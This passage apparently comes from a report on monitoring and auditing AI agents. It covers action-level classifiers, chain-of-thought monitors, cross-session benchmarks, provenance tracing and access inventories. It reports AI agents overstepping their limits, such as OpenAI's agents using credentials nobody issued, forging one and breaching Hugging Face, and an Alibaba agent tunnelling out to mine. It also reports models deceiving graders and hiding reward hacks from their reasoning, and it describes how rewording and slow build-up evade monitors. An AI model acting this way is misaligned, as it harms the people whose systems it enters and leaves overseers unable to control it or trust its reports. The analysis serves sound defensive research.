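OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent Codex, called auto-review, covers fewer actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to act outside it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex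 found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists probing for credentials and "broad or persistent security weakening" among the actions the product should block. But an agent that uses access it already has may never trigger a review. For example, the agents left the first notes on OpenAI's package server using a credential that OpenAI had given them.

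### Before the action or after it

Auto mode and auto-review judge a call before it runs, so they can prevent an agent from gaining access or resources. The agent has to wait for the verdict, so the review must be quick and use little compute, and it can only draw on what has happened so far. A review afterwards can take longer and cover the whole transcript, including what a step led to. But by then the agent already has the access, so if a reviewer flags the maintenance agent's token, somebody still has to revoke it.

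OpenAI relies partly on reviewing its own research agents' actions after they happen. Since the Hugging Face incident, it has expanded its *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a model reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The monitors also check tool actions and sequences of activity. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

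OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the current internal system. The first layer is activation probes, small detectors that read the numbers a model computes as it works. Next come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The order resembles Anthropic's two-stage classifier, presumably because a company can run a check that takes little compute on everything but can thoroughly investigate only a few cases.

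### How often these monitors are wrong

A monitor's *recall* is the share of dangerous actions it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it flags.

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees. It measured recall on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far while trying to help, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Trębacz and colleagues tested auto-review on artificial cases of the same overeagerness and on requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode that gave a much less favourable result. The test used 128 scenarios built from four routine maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

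| Monitor | Dangerous cases | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, quick stage only | 52 real overeager actions | 93.4% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 94.3% | 0.4% |
| Auto-review | Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
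| Auto mode, stress test | 142 actions beyond what the user had authorised | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The first two rows show that the full pipeline would raise about 40 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary calls, compared with about 850 for the quick stage alone, but it misses 17% of overeager actions instead of 6.6%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

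The 83% figure is rough because, with only 52 cases, each one moves it by about two percentage points. That imprecision is far too small to explain the gap between 83% and 19%. The gap probably comes from the choice of cases, since the stress test used requests that left it unclear what the user had authorised, and the classifier was already weakest at judging that. Another Claude model labelled the cases, with some human checking. The published counts also imply that the fixed rules let through 51 of the 115 misses before they reached the classifier. Recall therefore depends heavily on the test cases, and none of these percentages predicts how much of a slow build-up a monitor would catch.

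Users' approval is also doubtful evidence that an action is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the time. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, which may have made them careless. Still, real users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests.

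Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that sell the monitors, though Anthropic hired the safety organisation Apollo Research to attack auto mode with artificial cases. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after repairs. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire were beginning independent evaluations that include its monitoring systems.

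### The maintenance agent under review

Suppose a monitor gives each step of the maintenance agent's week a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm at 60. The year-long token might score 30, the nightly job 45, the outside connection 50 and the rented machine 25, so the monitor would raise no alarm all week. These numbers are invented, but low scores would be fair because the agent's log gave good reasons for the steps.

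Lowering the threshold to 40 would flag the job and the connection, but also the administrators' other nightly jobs and every support session with a supplier, nearly all of which are legitimate. The number of false alarms a company can handle depends partly on how rare real build-up is.

A monitor with rules as strict as Anthropic's, which explicitly cover scheduled jobs, might well stop the agent on Tuesday. The agent would then explain that copies sometimes stall overnight, and the person would approve the job because the explanation is true. The company would end up with the nightly job even though the monitor worked as designed.

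Changing the threshold would not solve the timing problem either. On Monday the agent needed a token that lasted longer than an hour, so a strict reviewer might object to the token lasting a full year but would not object to the agent having one. The agent stopped needing the token when the task ended on Friday evening, but it made no tool call then for a monitor to judge.

### Steps that are violations on their own

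Defenders of action-level monitoring can reply that serious build-up rarely consists only of small steps. Some steps are wrong in any context, such as using an administrator credential that nobody issued, which OpenAI's agents did on 26 June and again in July. On 13 May, about eight weeks before the breach, an agent took a less dramatic step of the same kind when it used a Hugging Face user's leaked token to look for a missing file. A monitor would not have needed to understand the message board or predict what the agents would do next to stop such steps.

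Action-level monitoring is most useful for clear violations, because a rule against them flags little legitimate work. Anthropic reports a case from its own use in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account. The classifier caught the mismatch between the request and the role before the command ran, so the agent never held the role. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants this done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

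However, a tool call does not show who issued the credential it uses, and the credential that OpenAI's agents made for themselves on 13 July passed as genuine. To recognise the violation, a monitor would need a record of what the agent had been given, or to catch the step that produced the credential. The billing case was easier because the request itself set the limit.

The reply also does not cover the maintenance agent, which created all four holdings with permissions the company had granted. The agent never used anyone else's credentials, so a rule against using credentials it was not issued would not flag it.

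### What written reasoning adds

Two identical tool calls can serve different purposes. An agent may create a year-long token because the standard one expires too soon, or to keep access after its task is over. The reasoning before the call may show which, sometimes several steps before anything harmful happens. In the Hugging Face incident, the reasoning was often informative. OpenAI found that the models were highly explicit about trying to deceive the automatic graders.

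Anthropic nevertheless does not show its classifier the agent's reasoning, because a persuasive justification could lead it to a bad decision. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic's engineers added the agent's messages and the tool results to its input. They think a shorter transcript leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the classifier. They regard the classifier and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary, because the classifier can block a harmful action even if the agent's reasoning doesn't reveal its purpose, while chain-of-thought monitoring can detect a bad purpose behind actions that look harmless.

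Both may miss an agent that means well. Anthropic observes that overeager behaviour is hard to catch because "there's no hostile reasoning" behind it. The maintenance agent's reasoning would match the log, with true and sensible explanations for all four steps. It would show a problem only if the agent had considered keeping the access for later, or had noticed the leftover access and decided to do nothing.

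Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training pressure meant to discourage reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) also acted on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

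The recall of a monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would therefore have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%. Anyone who judged progress by the wording alone would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

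This was one small run on shortcuts in training tasks, not credentials or connections, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere. Even so, a developer who wants to monitor a model's reasoning should avoid training the model on how that reasoning looks. Penalising only detected actions may not be enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues from an analysis of incentives that penalties from an imperfect monitor can reward undetected violations.

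### Testing monitors on a known incident

OpenAI has run both kinds of monitor on records of the Hugging Face incident. The evaluations involved had not used auto-review, so OpenAI later applied it to a set of rollouts (recordings of single attempts at a task). Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout tested, though OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. OpenAI also reports that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

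These results suggest that the records contained enough evidence of misconduct and that existing methods could recognise it. If so, part of the problem was that OpenAI had earlier concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on staff use of coding agents rather than on research runs like these. Extending a working monitor to more runs is much easier than inventing a new one.

However, the tests don't measure the false positive rate. A monitor that flagged every action would also have passed, and OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions were flagged in either test. That number matters a great deal in a hacking evaluation, because much of what an agent is supposed to do looks like an attack. OpenAI's later account of its monitoring lists audits of current internal traffic and simulated attacks alongside tests on recorded incidents. Audits of ordinary traffic would better measure how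 often a monitor raises false alarms.

OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when its staff knew what the agents had done. It acknowledges that its retrospective reviews became better at finding this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". A monitor's high score on the incident that shaped it is weak evidence that it will catch the next one, which may involve another service and other kinds of access.

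A recording also doesn't show how the agent would have responded to being blocked. If auto-review had blocked an early step, the agent would have tried something else or given up, and the later steps in the recording might never have happened. Catching most of the dangerous actions therefore doesn't show how much harm auto-review would have prevented. One early block could have prevented nearly all of it, or the agents could have needed only one of the missed actions to cause it.

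It is also uncertain whether paging the security team would help, because somebody has to act on the alert. On 27 June, the responders let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule would have required them to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false. That change might have made more difference than a better monitor.

An alert "more than a day" before the breach could also have been rather late for noticing build-up. Agents obtained Hugging Face's internal credentials on 11 July. OpenAI does not specify which activity would have triggered the alert, and one late on 9 July would fit its description. By then the agents were already back on the internet and controlled a machine outside OpenAI.

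## Linking events across sessions and agents

Suppose the maintenance agent does each day's work in a separate session, and the monitor keeps no record of earlier sessions. When the agent opens the outside connection on Wednesday, the connection looks like ordinary support from a supplier, because Wednesday's transcript doesn't include Monday's token or Tuesday's nightly job, which make the connection worrying.

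*Cross-session monitoring* evaluates steps from separate runs or several agents together. Companies already have reason to use it against deliberate misuse. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had about thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

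The Hugging Face incident was similar, although no outside attacker divided up the work. Agents shared leaked tokens through the board, so a token's source and its use could appear in different transcripts.

### What a monitor has to keep

To link Monday's token to Wednesday's connection, a monitor must establish that the same agent was responsible for both. Account names don't show this reliably. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential, and an agent in AISI's exercise spread its activity across several false identities.

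Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does not rely on user identity, because the attackers they consider can open as many accounts as they like. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all users. A second model reads the most suspicious items in a group only when the current request looks suspicious or the group has accumulated enough evidence. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a standard monitor at the same rate. It added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage over the standard monitor was larger when there was less harmless traffic.

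Linking events by similarity works for a divided attack because the pieces tend to resemble each other. An agent building up access and resources might obtain a token, a nightly job, a support connection and a rented machine. These have little in common except the agent that obtained them, so the agent's identity is probably a more useful link than similarity for detecting build-up.

The order of events matters because holdings can be combined only while they exist at the same time. If the agent had closed the connection before it created the token, nobody could have sent backups through that connection. Timestamps also help link records from different systems. Alibaba's staff, for example, used them to match firewall alerts to training logs.

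The origin of each item is harder to preserve. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that traces how outside content influences an agent's later actions. In one example, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast to its memory and, in a session days later, copies the figures into a report. The second session contains only a normal memory lookup and a normal report, so NeuroTaint labels the saved text with its source. It also saves its whole graph of sources and actions when a session ends and reloads it when the next one begins.

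On 400 test scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from a source to a sensitive action, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. An existing system found 54.0% of the flows, and 50.5% of its alarms were correct. NeuroTaint missed two of the 30 flows that crossed sessions or agents. However, it analyses runs only after they finish. It also tracks information rather than access, so its tests do not show whether it could trace access such as the year-long token.

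*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the authority for an action and the source of its data as separate facts. In this system, a person's approval covers one exact request in one session, for a limited time and number of uses. A claim of approval written in a document has no effect. The strict checks also interfere with honest work, with at least one refusal in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios.

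AGATE also has limited storage for its records of what agents have read and written, so it drops older records from past sessions. It keeps its list of protected files until the operator changes it. Dropping old records is a reasonable compromise for text that an agent may never use again, but a worse one for access. If AGATE drops the record of Monday's token after a month, the token will still work for another eleven months.

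### CSTM-Bench

The most direct test of cross-session monitoring is CSTM-Bench, a benchmark that Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, published in April. It has 26 categories of attack, including credential harvesting, role escalation and collusion between agents. Azarafrooz also sorts them by four operations, which describe how separate sessions add up to an attack:

| Operation | How the sessions combine |
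|---|---|
| Accumulate | Each stage builds on the one before |
| Compose | Unrelated-looking pieces form an attack only when put together |
| Launder | Sensitive material passes through a harmless-looking intermediate step, such as a summary |
| Inject on reader | Harmless messages, once joined together, become instructions to the monitoring model |

The benchmark's attacker always has a plan. "Accumulate" is the closest to a build-up of access and resources, but in it a person leads the agent from one stage to the next.

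A pattern is a violation only if it breaks a rule, so every scenario comes with one of seven short written policies. For example, the policy for an agent that manages servers allows it to handle deployments and incidents within approved procedures, but forbids it to escalate its privileges or touch live systems without approval. A monitor can compare the agent's history with this policy, much as it could with a list of what the maintenance task required.

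Each of the benchmark's two sets contains 54 scenarios: 26 attacks, one per category, and 28 harmless histories. Half of the harmless histories are routine work, and the other 14 are harder because they look like attacks but stay within policy. Some of these contain a long run of approvals followed by one more request, and others split an instruction between parallel agents. Azarafrooz reports false alarms separately for the two kinds, which is useful because real administrators generate a lot of traffic that looks odd to an outsider.

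A language model wrote the sessions from plans that Azarafrooz prepared by hand. A set has about 1,100 sessions, and only 109 messages in it contain part of an attack.

To make the harder set, Azarafrooz took the attack sessions that a single-session judge had flagged and had a stronger model reword them, for up to six rounds, until the judge let them pass. The rewording had to keep the concrete details that tie sessions together, such as file names. It succeeded for 90 of 113 sessions. In 12 of the 26 attacks, no session still looked like a violation by itself. (One passage of the paper gives 14, but the result tables imply 12.)

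### Three readers of the same history

Azarafrooz compared three monitors, which the paper calls readers. All three use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ mainly in how much of the history the model receives.

The single-session judge reads one session at a time and flags the scenario if any session violates the policy. The full-log reader receives every incoming message in chronological order and gives one verdict on the whole history. The bounded memory passes on at most 50 fragments, which it chooses by how unusual they are. To measure this, software converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, *x*, and compares it with example messages that comply with the policy:

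s(*x*) = ½ (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here μ is the average of the compliant examples and Σ describes how they vary, so the score rises as a message moves away from normal work. The memory keeps only messages that score above a threshold, set so that about 90% of the compliant examples score below it. If more than 50 messages qualify, it merges similar ones.

| Reader | Attacks caught, original set | Attacks caught, reworded set | False alarms, routine work | False alarms, hard harmless cases |
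|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session judge | 26 of 26 (100%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 (88%) | 13 of 26 (50%) | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Bounded memory | 25 of 26 (96%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The false alarms are the same for both sets because Azarafrooz did not reword the harmless scenarios.

The single-session judge and the full-log reader each lost roughly half their recall on the reworded set. The judge's drop was almost guaranteed, because the rewording continued until the judge stopped flagging the text. The full-log reader's drop is more informative, because the rewording was not optimised against it. It also had enough room for every history, since the longest took up under 15% of what the model can read at once. In six scenarios, the full-log reader did not flag a session that the judge still flagged,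 even though the full log included it. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages carry less weight among many ordinary ones.

The bounded memory did best, but its lead is smaller where linking matters most. Azarafrooz's lists of the attacks each reader missed imply that, of the 12 attacks in which no single session looked wrong, the bounded memory caught six and the full-log reader caught five. Nearly all of the bounded memory's lead comes from the other 14 attacks, of which it caught 13 and the full-log reader eight. It was therefore much better at detecting a suspicious session among many others, but barely better at detecting a pattern made entirely of innocent-looking sessions, such as the maintenance agent's week.

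The results by category are consistent with this, though each category has only one scenario per set. All three readers caught the role escalation attack even after rewording. The full-log reader and the bounded memory also caught credential harvesting, which the judge missed. None caught the reworded versions of tacit collusion between agents or of an attack passed through sub-agents. The bounded memory keeps a separate store for each scenario and policy, and Azarafrooz notes that it cannot detect coordination that exists only in the relations between agents. This is a serious gap because OpenAI's agents coordinated through their message board.

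### How far to trust the results

With only 26 attacks per set, the detection rates are imprecise. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the true rate is about 54% to 86% when a monitor catches 19 of 26 attacks, and 32% to 68% when it catches 13. Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every number as an indication of direction, not a precise estimate. The monitoring models and the model that did the rewording were all Claude models, and the prompts were unrefined first drafts. Another company's model with a better prompt might do much better on the full log.

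We can also learn little from the test about the effect of limiting memory to 50 fragments, because each attack scenario contains only 22 to 40 messages and could never fill the memory. The improvement must have come from the filter on what enters memory, the order in which the fragments appeared, or the different instructions the model received with them. Azarafrooz leaves open how much the instructions contributed. An agent that runs for months would fill the memory, and nobody has yet reported how well the method works on this benchmark once that happens.

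The recall figures also do not show how early a monitor would flag an attack. The benchmark's main measure is meant to count only attacks caught before the harmful step. But the full-log reader gives its verdict after reading the whole history, and the scoring then treats every piece of the attack as detected. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the bounded memory's figure is not a strict test of timing either. Timing matters a great deal for build-up because a warning is most useful before the agent uses the access.

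Azarafrooz combines detection and running cost in one score:

CSTM = 0.7 × F1 + 0.3 × stability

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and one minus the false positive rate, so it is low if either is low. The paper calls one minus the false positive rate "precision", which normally means the share of alarms that are correct. Stability is the share of the memory's ordered contents that stay in place from one check to the next. A stable memory takes less compute because a model can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt.

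The combined score is a poor way to rank these three readers. The judge and the full-log reader have no memory, so both get the full 1.0 for stability, while the bounded memory got about 0.4. On the original set, the bounded memory therefore scored 0.775, below the full-log reader's 0.868 and the judge's 0.809, although the judge flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. A reader with no memory that never raised an alarm would score 0.3. F1 alone is a fairer comparison. On that measure, the bounded memory scored 0.93, the full-log reader 0.81 and the judge 0.73.

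### Whether prompts reveal more than logs

All three readers look at the messages sent to the agent, not at what the agent did. Azarafrooz defends this choice with a theorem from information theory. An attacker has a goal (G), which shapes the prompts (P). The prompts lead to the agent's execution (E), and the execution leaves logs (L):

G → P → E → L

In a chain like this, each link depends on the earlier ones only through the link just before it. The data processing inequality then states that information about the goal can be lost along the way but never gained:

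I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

The mutual information between goal and prompts, I(G; P), measures in bits how much knowing the prompts reduces uncertainty about the goal. If an agent refuses a request or a file doesn't exist, for example, the attempt may leave little trace in the system's logs, but the prompt still contains the request. Azarafrooz concludes that monitors should read prompts rather than try to reconstruct intentions from logs afterwards.

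The theorem is correct, but it applies only if the goal comes before the prompts and affects the logs only through them. An agent that gathers access without being asked does not meet this condition. At Alibaba, for example, nothing in the prompts pointed to the tunnel or the mining. Such an agent's goal depends on its training and the obstacles it meets as well as on its prompt. The logs then reflect information that was never in the prompt, and the inequality no longer guarantees that prompts are at least as informative about the goal as logs.

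Suppose that a company gives a thousand agents the same prompt and ten of them gather access they do not need. Because the prompt is the same for every agent, it provides zero bits of information about which ten did so. A complete log of the access each agent gained would identify them. The log would provide about 0.08 bits per agent, which is the total uncertainty about an event with a 1% chance.

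Real prompts are sometimes more informative. In OpenAI's tests, the agents on the message board mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved. Someone who read only the task descriptions and knew which tasks were unsolved could have predicted where trouble was more likely, but not what the agents would collect.

The benchmark's own results also weaken the practical conclusion. The bounded memory is a filtered version of the incoming messages, so by the same inequality it cannot contain more information about the attacker's goal than the full log. Yet the reader using the bounded memory caught 19 reworded attacks, while the full-log reader caught 13. The amount of information in a record is evidently a poor predictor of how much a given model will get out of it.

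Reading prompts is still a good way to catch deliberate misuse because it can expose a plan before any harm occurs. But a reviewer reading the maintenance agent's prompts would find only one reasonable request to move some backups.

### Following effects through the system

Several research groups have tried to connect what an agent was asked to do with what then happened on the machine. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, a system that combines records of tool calls and messages between agents with operating system records of programs starting, files opening and data crossing the network. AScope aligns the two sets of records by time and joins them into a graph whose nodes are agents, programs, files and network addresses.

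A language model then marks sensitive items such as passwords, and each event gets a weight *w* that rises with the sensitivity of the material, the type of operation and whether the destination is untrusted. AScope scores a path of *m* connected events by adding up the weights:

Score = Σ γ^(tₘ − tᵢ) × *w*ᵢ

The factor γ is at most 1. When it is below 1, events count for less the longer they happened before the last event on the path, at time tₘ. The highest-scoring paths go to a supervisor model, which checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data reached an untrusted destination, and whether anything gained privileges without authorisation.

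The researchers tested AScope on ten attack scenarios of their own, with about 2,000 log entries each. It identified 55 of the 72 agents, programs, files and addresses involved in the attacks, with two false identifications. It did less well at reconstructing whole paths, recovering 13 of 23 and producing three false ones. When the same supervisor model read the raw logs without AScope's graph, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for identifying the items involved fell from 85.3% to 21.9%. In CSTM-Bench, too, the full log was not the best input for a model.

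All ten scenarios contained attacks, so they do not show how often AScope flags harmless runs, but a separate test on 645 published agent traces gives some idea. AScope caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks and flagged 22.7% of the other traces. An existing monitor caught just as many attacks but flagged 9.8% of the other traces. The traces had no operating-system records, so AScope lacked half of its evidence.

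The time discount is a questionable choice for slow build-up. It makes sense for an attack that unfolds in minutes, since recent events are more likely to belong together. But a token acquired on Monday is just as useful on Friday, and a discount strong enough to matter over days would shrink the token's contribution just as agents acquire the other holdings.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works only at the level of the operating system and uses no language model. The program marks the agent's process (a running program) and, by fixed rules, extends the mark to any process that a marked process starts, any file that a marked process writes, and any process that later reads such a file. When a marked process ends, the program links it back to the process that started it, so short-lived helpers stay in the record.

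In a controlled test, Agent-Warden reconstructed a chain of events that passed from one process to another through a file and was missing from the agent's own trace. Monitoring added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of the test workloads, which is low enough to leave it on permanently, as detecting build-up over weeks would require. Cui and colleagues do not try to infer intent. A mark means only that something is connected with the agent, and that connection may be innocent.

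The marks also accumulate, because the rules spread them but do not remove them from a file or process that still exists. An agent that handles all of a company's backups could therefore mark a large part of the system. Agent-Warden covers processes and ordinary files, but a token or a rented machine may exist only in a cloud provider's records. Even a complete chain from the agent to the token would not show whether the token still works. Finding that out requires an inventory of the agent's current access.

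## Auditing what an agent holds and can reach

In a *state-level audit*, the auditor lists the accounts, keys, permissions, scheduled jobs, running programs, open connections and machines that exist at a given time, and ties each one to an owner and a purpose. The auditor then compares the list with what the current work needs, and somebody has to explain or remove whatever is left over. Security teams were making such inventories long before AI agents existed, because departed staff, forgotten programs and intruders all leave access behind.

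Companies usually manage access better for people than for programs. Employees get access when they join, and it changes when they change jobs and ends when they leave. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that service accounts (accounts for programs), keys, tokens and AI agents outnumber people many times over and are created outside this process. Programmers embed keys in code, permissions stay in place indefinitely, and nobody checks whether they are still needed. The paper recommends measures including credentials that expire within minutes, permissions for one task at a time, and reviews as frequent as those for staff.

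Official advice on AI agents is recent. NIST, the US standards agency, collected comments until 2 April on its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with five partner agencies.

### The maintenance agent on Saturday morning

Suppose an auditor examines the maintenance agent on Saturday, after its task has ended. No single system lists everything the agent has, so the auditor consults five:

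| Where the auditor looks | What the auditor finds | Does the agent still need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage service's list of tokens | Token valid for a year | No, the copying is finished | Revoke it |
| Server's list of scheduled jobs | Nightly job | No, there are no copies left to restart | Delete it |
| Firewall's list of open connections | Connection to the supplier's machine | Only if a support case is still open | Ask the supplier, then close it |
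| Cloud provider's list of machines | Large rented machine | No, the restore test worked | Save the test results, then switch it off |
| Company's list of accounts | The agent's own account | Only if the company has more work for it | Keep it, with permissions for the next task |

The first four entries list the agent's account as their creator, and the auditor traces that account to the engineer who assigned the work. The engineer can give a good reason for every item, but the auditor wants to know whether the agent needs it now.

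The auditor also finds a copy of the token in the nightly job's settings. Deleting the job would remove this copy, but the server's backups may contain others. Revoking the token makes every copy useless, including those nobody has found.

### Comparing access with need

A permission review covers one part of the audit. It calculates a difference between two sets:

excess = granted permissions − required permissions

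Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, compared the permissions granted with the permissions needed in 789 open-source applications built for Amazon's cloud. Their program finds each call to a cloud service in an application's source code, looks up the permission that the call requires, and lists the granted permissions that no call requires. In one task-management application, each of five functions had the same six permissions but needed only one, so the function that displayed tasks could also delete them.

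Of the 789 applications, 47.7% had excess permissions. These applications raised the overall average to about 419 permissions, while the average number needed was 1.55. Much of the excess came from wildcards, which grant everything that matches a pattern, such as all 106 actions in Amazon's storage service. The finding most relevant to the build-up of access is that 18.8% of the applications had unneeded permissions that could help them gain further privileges.

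An agent's access can also grow without anyone at the company changing it. In December 2021, Amazon mistakenly changed a ready-made access policy to allow reading stored files, when it was meant to allow reading only information about them. A fresh list of the agent's permissions would include a change like this, but a log of its actions would not.

These applications are ordinary programs, and their source code determines which permissions they need. An AI agent decides what to do as it works, so an auditor needs another source for the "required" side of the calculation. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) suggests using the task itself. Because the task is text, a system can work out the required permissions when someone assigns the work and withhold all other credentials, so the agent can't misuse them.

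This depends on how much the text reveals about later needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in a code repository. The user's next task, repairing a failed build, requires permission to write code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Needs can also emerge late within a single task. For example, the maintenance agent's instructions didn't mention copies that take longer than an hour or the supplier's support staff.

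A simpler test is whether anyone has used a permission recently. This test would remove many permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's finding that identities used only 1% of their permissions. But the test would miss the maintenance agent's token if the nightly job presents it on every run, because the token would appear to be in regular use.

### What several permissions allow together

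A review that checks permissions one at a time can miss what they allow in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes two ways this happens. An agent that cannot access sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. An agent may also be able to influence other agents and so gain access through their permissions.

Security teams use *attack graphs* to examine combinations. A graph of this kind connects the things an intruder or agent could obtain, with arrows from what each step requires to what it provides. To find everything within reach, an analyst starts with the current holdings, adds whatever one more step would provide, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Some steps require several holdings at once. For the maintenance agent, a small graph might contain these steps:

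| Step | Requires | Provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token | Contents of every backup |
| 2 | Contents of every backup | Passwords in old configuration files |
| 3 | Passwords that still work | The systems behind them |
| 4 | Contents of every backup, nightly job and open connection | Nightly transfers of company data to an outside machine |

A permission review would record the token as read access to backups. The graph shows that it may lead to live systems as well, because backups often contain old passwords. It also helps the auditor decide what to remove first. Closing the connection prevents only step 4, whereas revoking the token prevents all four, provided that nobody has read the backups yet. (The graph shows what is reachable but not how much each holding contributes, for which researchers have proposed numerical measures.)

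When several agents work together, the graph has to include the links between them. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a graph record called Agent-BOM for this purpose. In one of its case studies, a malicious agent claims authority it does not have and messages a second agent, which later sends emails without asking the user. Because the graph keeps messages and stored memories as well as permissions, an auditor can trace the emails back to the first agent.

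An attack graph contains only known steps. On 8 July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. A graph of known permissions from that morning would probably have shown no route to the internet.

### How well investigators find what is left behind

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can investigate a computer after a break-in. The researchers attacked ten of their own cloud machines and saved a copy of each disk. An agent received the copy, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to report what had happened and plan the repairs. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions could trigger alerts. The rest changed the disk without triggering any.

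The test had 280 checkpoints and covered 23 models, all running in the same agent software. Each checkpoint was worth up to five points, with three for detection (one each for finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and identifying the correct cause) and two for the repair plan. Three language models from different developers marked every report, and their marks agreed closely with a human expert's in a sample of 60 checkpoints (a correlation of 0.96).

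The table gives the 23 models' average scores, some calculated from the paper's scores for each model. The last column is for a commercial scanner that compares files with known patterns.

| Category | Detection by agents | Repair plans by agents | Detection by scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files, processes and addresses | 75.4% | 46.7% | 43.6% |
| Unsafe settings | 69.1% | 55.3% | 20.7% |
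| Software flaws | 63.3% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Quality of the investigation | 59.9% | 31.8% | Not tested |
| Persistence mechanisms | 58.8% | 36.7% | 2.1% |

Agents did worst at detecting persistence mechanisms, though only slightly worse than on the general quality of their investigations. Wang and colleagues explain that a malicious process often triggers an alert that an agent can follow, while a scheduled job or an altered start-up file may give no signal. An agent has to search the whole machine to find a job or file like this, but most agents followed the alerts instead.

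A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave some agents a written routine from a professional incident-response team that contained no information about the ten machines. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score for persistence rose from 68% to 88%, and its score for repair plans from 49% to 75%. But with the same routine, GLM-5.1's overall detection score fell by 12 points on one machine and 11 on another, perhaps because it stopped looking once it had finished the routine.

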